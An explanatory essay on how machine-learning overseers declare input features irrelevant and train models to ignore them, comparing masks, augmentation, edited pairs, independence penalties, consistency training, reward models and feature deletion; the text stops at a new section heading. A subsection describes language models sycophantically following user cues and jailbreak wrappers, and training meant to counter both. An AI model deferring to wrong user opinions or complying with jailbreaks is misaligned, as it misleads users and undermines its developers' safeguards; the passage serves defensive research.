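# When overseers declare features irrelevant and the model learns to ignore them

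## What does it mean to call a feature irrelevant?

People who train machine-learning systems often decide in advance that some property of the input should not affect the output, and they train the system to ignore it. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits might be required to give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. A 0 or an 8 is still the same digit when turned, but a 6 becomes a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses these digits to examine when such a requirement helps. The paper calls the requirement correct for the 0, incorrect for the 6, and extrinsic for the 4, because upside-down 4s do not appear in the data. A model that must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same answer cannot tell 6s from 9s, however many examples it trains on, and the paper proves a minimum error rate for such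 cases.

A *model* is the program that training produces. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output. Training usually starts with many inputs, each paired with its right answer, called a *label* (such as "6" or "9"), and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a colour, a word, a patient's sex or the orientation of a digit. The *overseer* is whoever decides what the model should and should not respond to, which may be the annotator who writes the labels, a developer, a domain expert or the author of a rule.

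*Invariance* to a feature means that the model's output stays the same when that feature changes. A *mistaken invariance* is an invariance to a feature that, in some cases, changes the right answer. The same feature can be irrelevant in other cases, which can mislead an overseer. For example, orientation is irrelevant to 0s and 8s, so an overseer who had looked only at those would have good reason to think it irrelevant to digits in general.

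### Four claims behind one word

An overseer who calls a feature irrelevant could mean any of these:

- the feature does not cause the label (call it *non-causal*);
- the feature adds no predictive information for someone who already knows the other features (*uninformative*);
- the link between the feature and the label changes from one setting to another (*unstable*);
- the model may not use the feature, whatever it predicts (*forbidden*).

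Researchers often mix up different senses of irrelevance. In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is a non-causal one, but when Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, only 4% used causation to define the term. About 44% called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise, 36% because it was not relevant to the task, 28% because it was harmful, and 18% because a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). The first of these four usages fits most experiments, so a *spurious feature* is one that goes with the label in the training data but whose link to the label fails in other settings. A *robust feature* has a link that holds across settings.

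A feature can be non-causal but still informative and stable, as night brightness is for predicting tides. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Floodlights on the beach would not change the tides, so brightness is non-causal. But the link is steady, and as Bell and Wang point out, a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

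Now give that model the moon's phase as well. If the sky were always clear, brightness would already reveal everything about the phase that bears on the tide, and the phase would add nothing, even though it is the cause. It would matter again on the first cloudy night. The standard formal definition of irrelevance guards against this. As *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) restates it from Kohavi and John's work of 1997, a feature $F$ is irrelevant to a label $C$ only if, for *every* set $S$ of other features, including the empty one,

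$$P(C \mid S, F) = P(C \mid S).$$

The phase fails this test because it predicts the tide very well on its own. It is "weakly relevant", which means that it is informative but can be left out as long as its replacement is available.

In medical diagnosis, an overseer who wants a model to rely only on causes will exclude symptoms, because symptoms don't cause the disease. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) works through a simplified example in which a model for diagnosing skin cancer moves from one population of patients to another with different skin tones. One symptom changes its appearance with skin tone and becomes misleading. Another may not change, and if it doesn't, a model that uses it can outperform one restricted to causes. More generally, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that stable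 features can be causes of the label, effects of it (provided the setting does not also act on them), or other causes of those effects. The fact that a feature is not a cause is therefore a poor reason to think it is unstable.

A feature can also be unstable yet highly informative in the data being used. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient, because hospitals place it slightly differently and its position helped predict how common the disease was. The token was informative within those hospitals, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern at a fourth. Calling a feature unstable therefore requires saying across which settings, since every correlation would count as spurious if it had to hold in every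 conceivable one. Researchers seldom list those settings.

Unlike a metal token, sex is a feature that the law sometimes forbids people to use. EU law used to let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if sex was a determining factor in the risk, based on what the directive called "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" (quoted in JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender*, 2011). The European Court of Justice struck down this exemption in Test-Achats on 1 March 2011, holding that an exemption with no end date worked against equal treatment (summarised in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU*, 2011). Guidelines from the European Commission (2011) then applied the unisex rule to premiums and benefits, without exception, from 21 December 2012. The exemption had covered only cases where sex predicted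 the risk, so ending it forbade insurers to use a feature that was clearly informative.

American courts have reached the opposite conclusion about the same feature, sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examines COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend without taking sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A judge who applied one cut-off to everybody would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved this because it makes the estimates more accurate.

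The courts disagreed about whether sex's predictive value was enough to justify using it, and neither based its ruling on a finding that sex fails to predict. Researchers can still study such judgments. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with human participants and concludes that fairness comparisons between defendants should consider age and sex but ignore race. An experiment like that can establish what people find acceptable, but it can't show that they are wrong.

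The main divide among the four claims is between fact and values. An overseer who calls a feature "non-causal", "uninformative" or "unstable" is making a claim of fact and can be mistaken. Calling a feature "forbidden" is a choice of values. The loss from forbidding it can be measured (two points of COMPAS score, in Broward County), and people may change their minds when they see that loss, but no measurement can refute the choice. Problems start when an overseer moves from "we may not use this" to "this makes no difference".

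### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the idea of ignoring a feature a precise form. Let $X$ be the input, $f$ the model, and $Z$ whatever the analyst thinks should not influence the output. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with everything else left alone. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

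$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero. In words: take any input, imagine the version of it in which only $Z$ had been different, and the model must give both the same output. If a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews has this property for type of cuisine, then changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" leaves its rating where it was.

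The label does not appear in this equation. Counterfactual invariance requires the model's prediction to stay the same when $Z$ changes, but the analyst has to decide from knowledge of the task whether the *right answer* also stays the same. Veitch and colleagues write that calling a dependence spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst".

In one of their examples, a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and its overseer wants it to ignore whether the review is positive or negative. Very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, and the detail helps shoppers. A counterfactually invariant model has to discard whatever in the text depends on the reviewer's enthusiasm, including this detail, "even when this information is useful in every domain". The model gives up nothing of value only when the link between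 the feature and the label is purely spurious.

Checking which features correlate with the label cannot replace an analyst's judgment about which features are irrelevant. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy example to show that this check fails in both directions. In the example, each short review is about either pizza or sushi and is either positive or negative. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. A pizza review is then positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 0.8 when $\alpha = 0.6$. The word "pizza" therefore correlates with the label, yet replacing it with "sushi" in any given review does not change whether the writer was pleased. The correlation is also fragile, since among reviewers who prefer sushi $\alpha$ would be negative and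 "pizza" would predict a negative review.

Less obviously, a feature can be relevant even if it doesn't correlate with the label on its own. Suppose four phrases are equally common: "was delicious" and "was not disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "was not delicious", which are negative. "Not", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur in one positive and one negative phrase, so none of them predicts the label on its own. But adding or removing "not" reverses the meaning every time. An overseer who dropped every word that showed no correlation with the label would drop all the words that determine it. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the spurious features without knowledge of the domain. This seems right, and it means that better statistics would not replace the overseer's judgment.

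### Why ignoring a feature is often right

Training models to ignore things can still be sensible, because models do pick up shortcuts that later fail. Veitch and colleagues showed this with Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They arranged the training data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful, then tested the models on data where the association was weaker or reversed. When 80% of positive reviews were helpful, a model with ordinary training did worse than chance. Models trained with a penalty for depending on sentiment did much better. They were slightly less accurate on data that resembled the training set, as one should expect, since they had given up a shortcut that worked there.

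The same researchers found a similar pattern in a task where a model has to classify whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often used words like "not", so a model could do well by detecting negation and hardly comparing the sentences. A suitable penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

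However, these conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which feature to remove and, in the Amazon experiment, had set the strength of the association themselves. Kostin and colleagues note that on realistic benchmarks, plain training frequently beats methods that restrict a model to features with a stable link to the label. Researchers usually cannot identify those features from the available data, and even when they can, the features may predict the label only weakly.

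### When the test repeats the judgment

An overseer who has trained a model to ignore something will want to check that it does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents CheckList, a method for testing language software, defines an *invariance test*, in which the tester makes edits to the input that preserve the label and expects the prediction to stay the same. A typical edit swaps one place name for another in a sentiment task. The test is easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer for either version. But someone has to decide that the edit preserves the label, usually the same person who decided what the model should ignore.

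In the digit example, a developer decides that orientation is irrelevant and trains the model on rotated images that keep their old labels. The developer then tests the model by rotating more images and counting how often its answer changes. A model that can tell a 6 from a 9 fails this test because its answer changes when a 6 is turned upside down, while a model that answers "6" to every 6 and every 9 passes.

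With digits, an ordinary accuracy test would quickly expose the mistake, because anyone can see that a 9 is not a 6. The mistake can last much longer when the labels come from people who share the overseer's belief. If annotators are told to disregard a feature, they will label every case as though it made no difference, and the accuracy test will then count the model's wrong answers as correct. The result is a *blind spot*, a set of cases that a model gets wrong because of a mistaken invariance and that its overseer's tests do not reveal.

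In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4 and two other language models that newer ones have since overtaken. Most of the tests required the answer to stay the same after an edit to the input. In about 27% of cases, the model passed although its original answer was wrong. Many of these must be ordinary errors that the model made twice, so the figure does not measure blind spots, but it does show that consistency is weak evidence of correctness.

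Their hand check of 967 failures bears more directly on the overseer's judgment. They found that about 38% were false alarms, most often because the edit had changed the input too much or too little. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings is harmless, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the sentiment score. A test that treats "great" and "superb" as equivalent would count that correct change as a failure.

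Image researchers had run into the problem some years before. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks fail to react to a wide range of changes that should matter, as well as reacting to changes that should not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) then tested models on images altered just enough to change how people labelled them. The models that best resisted small, meaningless alterations, which is what the usual robustness tests measure, agreed with people less often on these images.

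## How does a judgment of irrelevance get trained into a model?

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the model is doing. An overseer's opinion that a feature is irrelevant has no effect until it changes the training data, the loss, or the model's input. Developers can make that change in at least seven ways. The work required of the overseer ranges from marking every image to writing a single line of code, and mistakes enter each method at a different point.

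### Masks

A *mask* is an annotation marking the parts of an input that the model should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned masks into a penalty that many later methods build on. Take $N$ training examples with $D$ elements each, such as pixels. The annotator sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if element $d$ should be irrelevant in example $n$, and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

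$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which grows when the model gives the right class a low probability. In it, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right class for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. In the second term, the derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if element $x_{nd}$ changed slightly, and multiplying by the mask $A_{nd}$ confines the penalty to marked elements. The third term keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small, which makes the model smoother. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

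The label appears only in the first term, so the penalty for using a marked pixel is the same whether the pixel is a smudge or part of the digit. Training therefore enforces a wrong mask as strongly as a correct one.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary model got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With masks over the squares, the same kind of model got about 96% right, as it did on digits without squares.

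Developers usually choose a weight like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping whichever gives the best accuracy on *validation data*, examples held back from training. Ross and colleagues advise against this because the validation data may contain the same misleading feature as the training data. A model that used the grey squares would score very well on validation images that had them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size.

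The advice is sensible if the mask is right, but it removes a check on the mask. If an annotator has masked a feature that matters, validation accuracy falls as $\lambda_1$ rises, because the model is losing useful information. Accuracy also falls if the mask correctly covers a shortcut that works on the validation data. A developer who expects a drop from removing a shortcut therefore has no reason to check whether the mask is wrong. Telling the two cases apart takes data in which the masked feature has a different relationship to the label, and a developer with plenty of such data would have less need of masks.

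A wrong mask may not reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a model could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Models always learned the corner rule. When the researchers masked the corners, the models switched to the top-row rule, and 50 masked examples (about 0.2% of the data) were enough if every training step included some of them. Both rules were valid in these images. But if the top-row rule had later failed, those few masks would have moved the model away from a rule that still worked, while its accuracy on data like the training set stayed high.

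Masks let an annotator mark a corner as irrelevant in one image and leave it unmarked in the next, which suits features that matter only in some contexts. But the original penalty is fairly local. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed that it flattens the model's response at the training examples without guaranteeing anything between them. In a two-dimensional illustration, the boundary between the classes ran vertically past every training point, as the penalty required, but curved in the gaps, so the supposedly irrelevant vertical coordinate still affected the answer. Only heavy smoothing of the whole model straightened the boundary.

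Their alternative treats a mask $m$ as a description of permitted changes and minimises

$$\sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\kappa$ limits how far any one masked element may move. The model has to give the right label even under the worst change to the masked part that $\kappa$ allows. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the penalty on derivatives but apply it to the largest derivative in a region around each example, and report about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods. They needed masks for only a fifth of the training examples, and found that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. This is to be expected, because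 the better a method enforces a mask beyond the marked examples, the more damage a wrong mask can do.

### The perfect annotator

Most of the evidence that masks work comes from experiments in which the masks were right. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, built a system in which the model shows a person its prediction together with the parts of the input it relied on. The person then corrects the explanation. In their notation the correction is the set

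$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the user believes component } j \text{ to be irrelevant} \,\},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight that the explanation gives to component $j$. The system either turns the correction into a mask or makes copies of the example in which the rejected component is random and the label is unchanged. It is unusual to see the overseer's belief written into the mathematics so openly.

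The researchers tested this with a simulated annotator that gave correct labels and, they assumed for simplicity, correct and complete corrections. On images of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, accuracy rose from 48% without corrections to 82% with one altered copy per image and 85% with three. These figures show what a perfect annotator could achieve. For a harder task in the same paper, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves, the researchers say that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation should look like in the early stages of the disease.

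Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, noted that previous research had tested only correct feedback, and tried two kinds of imperfect feedback on six methods. When the mask covered only half of the misleading square, most methods still improved accuracy substantially. The other kind, an "arbitrary" mask, should have made no difference, but one method's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on digits and 37 on clothing. On digits, another method gained almost as much from the arbitrary mask as from the correct one, so it is unclear what the correct mask had contributed.

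The arbitrary masks covered a small area at the top or bottom edge of the image, chosen to avoid both the misleading square and the digit. An overseer who was wrong about what is irrelevant would cover part of the digit. The experiment shows that some methods still work with incomplete or pointless masks, but it does not show how a harmful mask would affect them.

### Altered copies

*Augmentation* means making altered copies of training inputs while keeping their labels, as with the rotated digits. The developer supplies a list of alterations and how strong each should be, and training minimises the usual loss on the altered copies:

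$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{t}\;\ell\big(f(t(x_n)),\, y_n\big),$$

where $t$ is an alteration drawn at random from the list. Wherever an alteration changes the right answer, the copy has a wrong label. That is how the upside-down 6 gets into the training data as a 6.

Augmentation has a bigger role in *contrastive learning*, which trains models on images without labels. The aim is an *encoder*, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers (a *representation*) from which other people can later build classifiers. *CIPER* (2023) describes the common recipe. The program makes two altered copies of each image in a batch. It then adjusts the encoder so that the two copies of one image get similar representations while copies of different images get dissimilar ones. For a copy with representation $z_i$ whose partner has $z_i'$, the usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

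$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including the partner, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar.

Without labels, the encoder learns what should count as the same thing only from the alterations. If one copy is in colour and the other in grey, the encoder can match them only by dropping colour, as *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (2024) points out. In practice, some colour information remains because training rarely converges fully. But *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour alterations left less colour information in the representation, and that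 classifiers for flowers and food then did worse.

The developer who chooses the alterations may not know what the encoder will be used for. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) objects that such methods assume implicit knowledge of which invariances later tasks will need. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) describes the alterations as prior assumptions about what leaves an object's identity intact, but found that intense colour changes improved an encoder trained without labels and harmed a model trained with labels. A developer could reasonably adopt the colour changes because they raise a benchmark score, without believing that colour is irrelevant. Someone who later downloads the encoder to sort ripe fruit from unripe would still get its invariance to colour.

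### Pairs edited by people

A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. People make these pairs for training in two ways, one of which treats the part that changes as relevant and the other as irrelevant.

In the simpler kind of edited pair, the label stays the same. For example, an editor replaces a man's name with a woman's in a job application, and training penalises the model if its output changes, which marks the name as irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues note that such pairs enforce counterfactual invariance directly, since the model sees both versions, but that they are hard to produce for language and that models may fail to generalise from them. Rewriting a whole review as though its author had been in a worse mood, for instance, is much harder than swapping a name.

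In the other kind, the editor changes the text just enough to reverse the label. The edit marks what matters, and everything the editor leaves alone becomes irrelevant by implication. Take an invented film review: "Superb acting. I watched it twice." An editor who has to make it negative might write: "Terrible acting. I watched it twice." The words "I watched it twice" now appear once in a positive review and once in a negative one. If editors do this throughout the data, the phrase will occur equally often with each label and

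$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"watched it twice"}) = \tfrac12 ,$$

so a model gains nothing from using it on its own. But watching a film twice is good evidence of liking it. The editor was looking for one sufficient change, found it in the adjective, and stopped.

Nobody in this example decided that repeat viewing was irrelevant. Instructions to edit as little as possible make this kind of mistake more likely when several parts of a text indicate the same answer.

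### Independence penalties

When editing the inputs is impractical, an analyst can work with records of the feature instead. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, $Y$ the label and $f(X)$ the model's output. A penalty can push the outputs for $Z=0$ and $Z=1$ towards the same distribution. Veitch and colleagues use a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical, and compare two penalties:

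$$\text{marginal: } \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

The marginal penalty compares all the examples with $Z=0$ to all those with $Z=1$. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label. The two penalties are in general incompatible, and the right one depends on how the data came about.

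Suppose first that the label causes the text. A film reviewer decides on a rating and then writes a review to explain it, and the analyst wants a model that infers the rating without relying on genre. Say 70% of romantic comedy reviews are positive and 30% of horror reviews are. A perfect model's predictions would match those percentages. The marginal penalty would apply to this difference between genres and push the model to make errors. The conditional penalty applies only to differences between genres among reviews with the same rating, and a perfect model has none.

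Sometimes the text causes the label, as when shoppers vote on whether a product review helped them and the model has to ignore the review's mood. If people who buy books write cheerful reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily, then a gloomy review that was voted helpful is less likely to be about a book. It probably got its votes for good content, while a cheerful one may have benefited from generous book buyers. The gloomy reviews among those voted helpful therefore have better content on average. A model that scored content alone would give them higher scores, and the conditional penalty would penalize it for doing so, so the marginal penalty is the right one here.

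(If the text causes the label but the link with $Z$ comes from how someone selected the data, and is purely spurious, the conditional penalty is right again.)

Veitch and colleagues created a meaningless feature by altering common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, using data where the label caused the text. With the conditional penalty, the correct choice for such data, changing the feature reversed the model's prediction in 1.4% of cases. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and the setting that achieved it reduced accuracy. On unaltered reviews of the same causal type, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was meant to ignore.

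So the analyst has to be right that $Z$ is irrelevant and about how it relates to the label. Even then, the penalty guarantees less than counterfactual invariance because it constrains groups of outputs. A model can treat two groups alike on average and still change its answer for individual members when $Z$ changes.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended this to several features at once with an algorithm called CACM (Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization). The user states how each feature relates to the label, and CACM picks the penalty to match. Write $X_c$ for the unobserved properties of the input that cause the label, and $A$ for the feature to ignore. The basic conditions are:

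- if $A$ is independent of the label, $X_c$ should be independent of $A$;
- if the label causes $A$, $X_c$ should be independent of $A$ among examples with the same label;
- if a common cause links $A$ and the label, $X_c$ should be independent of $A$;
- if the link comes from how someone selected the data, $X_c$ should be independent of $A$ among examples with the same label.

If the distribution of the label's causes varies between settings, such as hospitals, CACM makes these comparisons within each setting. It then penalises the model when its outputs (or its internal representation) violate the condition, again using MMD. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is right for all the relationships, which helps explain why methods with a fixed penalty do well on some datasets and badly on others. In photographs of toy objects where the lighting was correlated with the type of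 object, the right condition gave 85.4% accuracy and three wrong ones gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. Increasing the weight on a wrong condition reduced accuracy to below 40%.

Except in special cases, the data can't show which relationship holds. Kaur and colleagues say that a person generally has to supply it, though they argue that this is easier than drawing a full causal diagram. Their algorithm, CACM, also assumes that none of the listed features causes the label. The user decides that a feature's influence should be removed by putting it on the list, and CACM then chooses how to remove it.

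### Consistency training

With language models, the feature to ignore is often a *cue*, text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency training* teaches the model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this training on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions need a clean prompt, $p_{\text{clean}}$, paired with a wrapped prompt, $p_{\text{wrapped}}$, which contains the same question plus the cue.

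Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves its response $y_{\text{target}}$. Training then makes that response more probable after the wrapped prompt, by minimising

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}\big).$$

Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on the model's internal computation. As a language model processes a prompt, it builds up a list of numbers, its *activations*, for each piece of text at each of its layers. Write $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ for the activations at position $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with parameters $\theta$ reads prompt $p$. The ACT loss is

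$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The second part comes from the model as it was before training, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means training treats it as a fixed target. The loss therefore pulls the activations on the wrapped prompt towards the original activations on the clean one. It averages over all layers, but only over the text at the end that the two prompts share. When the researchers tried to match activations at every position, training became erratic.

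Neither loss includes the right answer, because the model supplies its own targets. This saves the developer from writing responses and keeps the targets up to date. But if the model gets a question wrong without the cue, BCT trains it to give the same wrong answer with the cue. Irpan and colleagues state that consistency methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompts. For *jailbreaks*, which are wrappers meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, they kept only cases where the model had refused the clean request.

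For users' opinions, the choice of cues can introduce the mistake. In the training pairs, the user always preferred an incorrect answer. A model could fit these pairs by learning to disregard only wrong opinions or all opinions, and neither loss favours the first over the second. The training data had no cases where the user was right and the model on its own would be wrong, which is when a user's hint is most valuable. The researchers acknowledge that models might generalise by "ignoring too much information". A later section covers whether they do.

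### Reward models

A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences whose scores developers then use to train another model. Given a question $Q$ and two answers, the usual form predicts that people will prefer $A_1$ to $A_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(Q,A_1) - r(Q,A_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to score length.

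One remedy is to show the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in something irrelevant and label them as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Crome that does this without anyone having to name the irrelevant features. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and everything not on the list counts as spurious. The model then rewrites answers to make one of the listed qualities better or worse, which gives pairs with a clear winner.

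For ties, the preferred version of Crome takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Two explanations of vaccines, one long and one short, are equally useless as replies to a question about cooking pasta. If the reward model still prefers the long one, its preference must come from something other than how well the answer meets the question. (The researchers also tried rewriting answers so that only the style changed, but found that the rewriting could change the substance as well.) With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, training minimises

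$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big].$$

The first sum rewards scoring the winner $w$ above the loser $l$. The second is smallest when the two tied answers have equal scores ($\Delta_{12}=0$).

A real quality can be wrongly treated as irrelevant if the language model leaves it off its list. Crome then makes no pairs that teach the reward model to value that quality, and the ties may teach the reward model to ignore it. For example, if one of two off-topic answers is polite and the other insulting, the tie label marks them as equally good. The original human preferences stay in the training data and may offset this, so the invariance is less strict than what masking a pixel can impose.

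Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that training on the rewritten answers recovers the true reward approximately. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so having thousands of them does little harm. The proof assumes that:

- every attribute is either present or absent;
- the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, through a quadratic formula with few terms;
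- the learned reward is also quadratic, but may include spurious attributes;
- no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one;
- each rewrite changes exactly one causal attribute and holds the other causal ones fixed.

The fourth assumption is doubtful because, as the paper itself notes, an answer's length can change with its clarity. The proof also assumes that the list of qualities is right, since the rewrites have to vary the true causes. It shows that a correct list is enough to protect against many unknown shortcuts, which is useful, but it doesn't cover an incomplete list.

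### Deleting the feature

The bluntest method is to remove the feature before the model can use it. In tabular data, the developer deletes a column. COMPAS, for example, leaves out race. The loss function stays the same, and the model cannot respond to the deleted column, although it may still infer the contents from other columns.

Ross and colleagues recount the case of a model that was meant to identify high-risk pneumonia patients but learned to rate those with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma were actually at greater risk, but hospitals had given them better care, so the records showed good outcomes. An overseer who noticed this might well delete the asthma column. The model would then stop rating asthmatic patients as safer than others, but it would treat asthma as making no difference, which is also wrong.

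For features that have no column, such as the sex of a person described in a text, developers can try to erase the concept from the model's internal representation. In the simplest version, they use labelled examples to find a direction $v$ (of length 1) along which the representation $h$ varies with the concept, and subtract that component:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v .$$

Later layers then receive $h'$. The developer chooses the concept and the labelled examples, and may choose either badly. If sex and pregnancy are correlated in the examples, for instance, erasing the direction for sex may remove some of the information about pregnancy that a medical model needs. The same erasure may also leave the concept encoded in other directions.

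Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion because even masks that people provide may be imprecise. With a penalty, a feature that matters enough can still influence the model, though its influence adds to the training loss. Deletion rules this out, and if the developer also discards the original column, nobody can later test whether the feature mattered.

The table compares the seven methods on who makes the judgment, how far the resulting invariance extends, and what a reviewer could examine afterwards.

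| Method | Who judges | How widely the invariance applies | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Annotator, for each input | Marked parts of inputs, mainly near the training examples; further with the methods of Heo and colleagues or Ghitu and colleagues | The masks, each attached to an example |
| Augmentation | Developer who picks the alterations | All training inputs, and every later task that uses the encoder | A list of alterations in the code, often without reasons |
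| Human-edited pairs | Editor, often without noticing | Whatever editors changed without changing the label, or left alone while reversing it | The edits, but no list of what editors overlooked |
| Independence penalties | Analyst who names the feature and its relation to the label | Groups of outputs on average, not each input | The named feature and, with CACM, the stated relation |
| Consistency training | Developer who writes the cues and selects the prompts | Prompts with similar cues, and possibly other information from users | The prompt pairs, but no statement of when a cue would be informative |
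| Reward models (Crome) | Language model that lists the qualities that count | Every answer the reward model scores, and any model trained on the scores | The list of qualities, but no list of what it excludes |
| Deletion or erasure | Whoever picks the column or concept | Every input; complete for the column itself, partial for an erased concept | The processing code, and the original data if someone kept them |

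## What does a mistaken invariance cost?

A mistaken invariance makes some errors unavoidable, as with the upside-down 6. Wang and colleagues proved a formula for the smallest possible share of wrong answers.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

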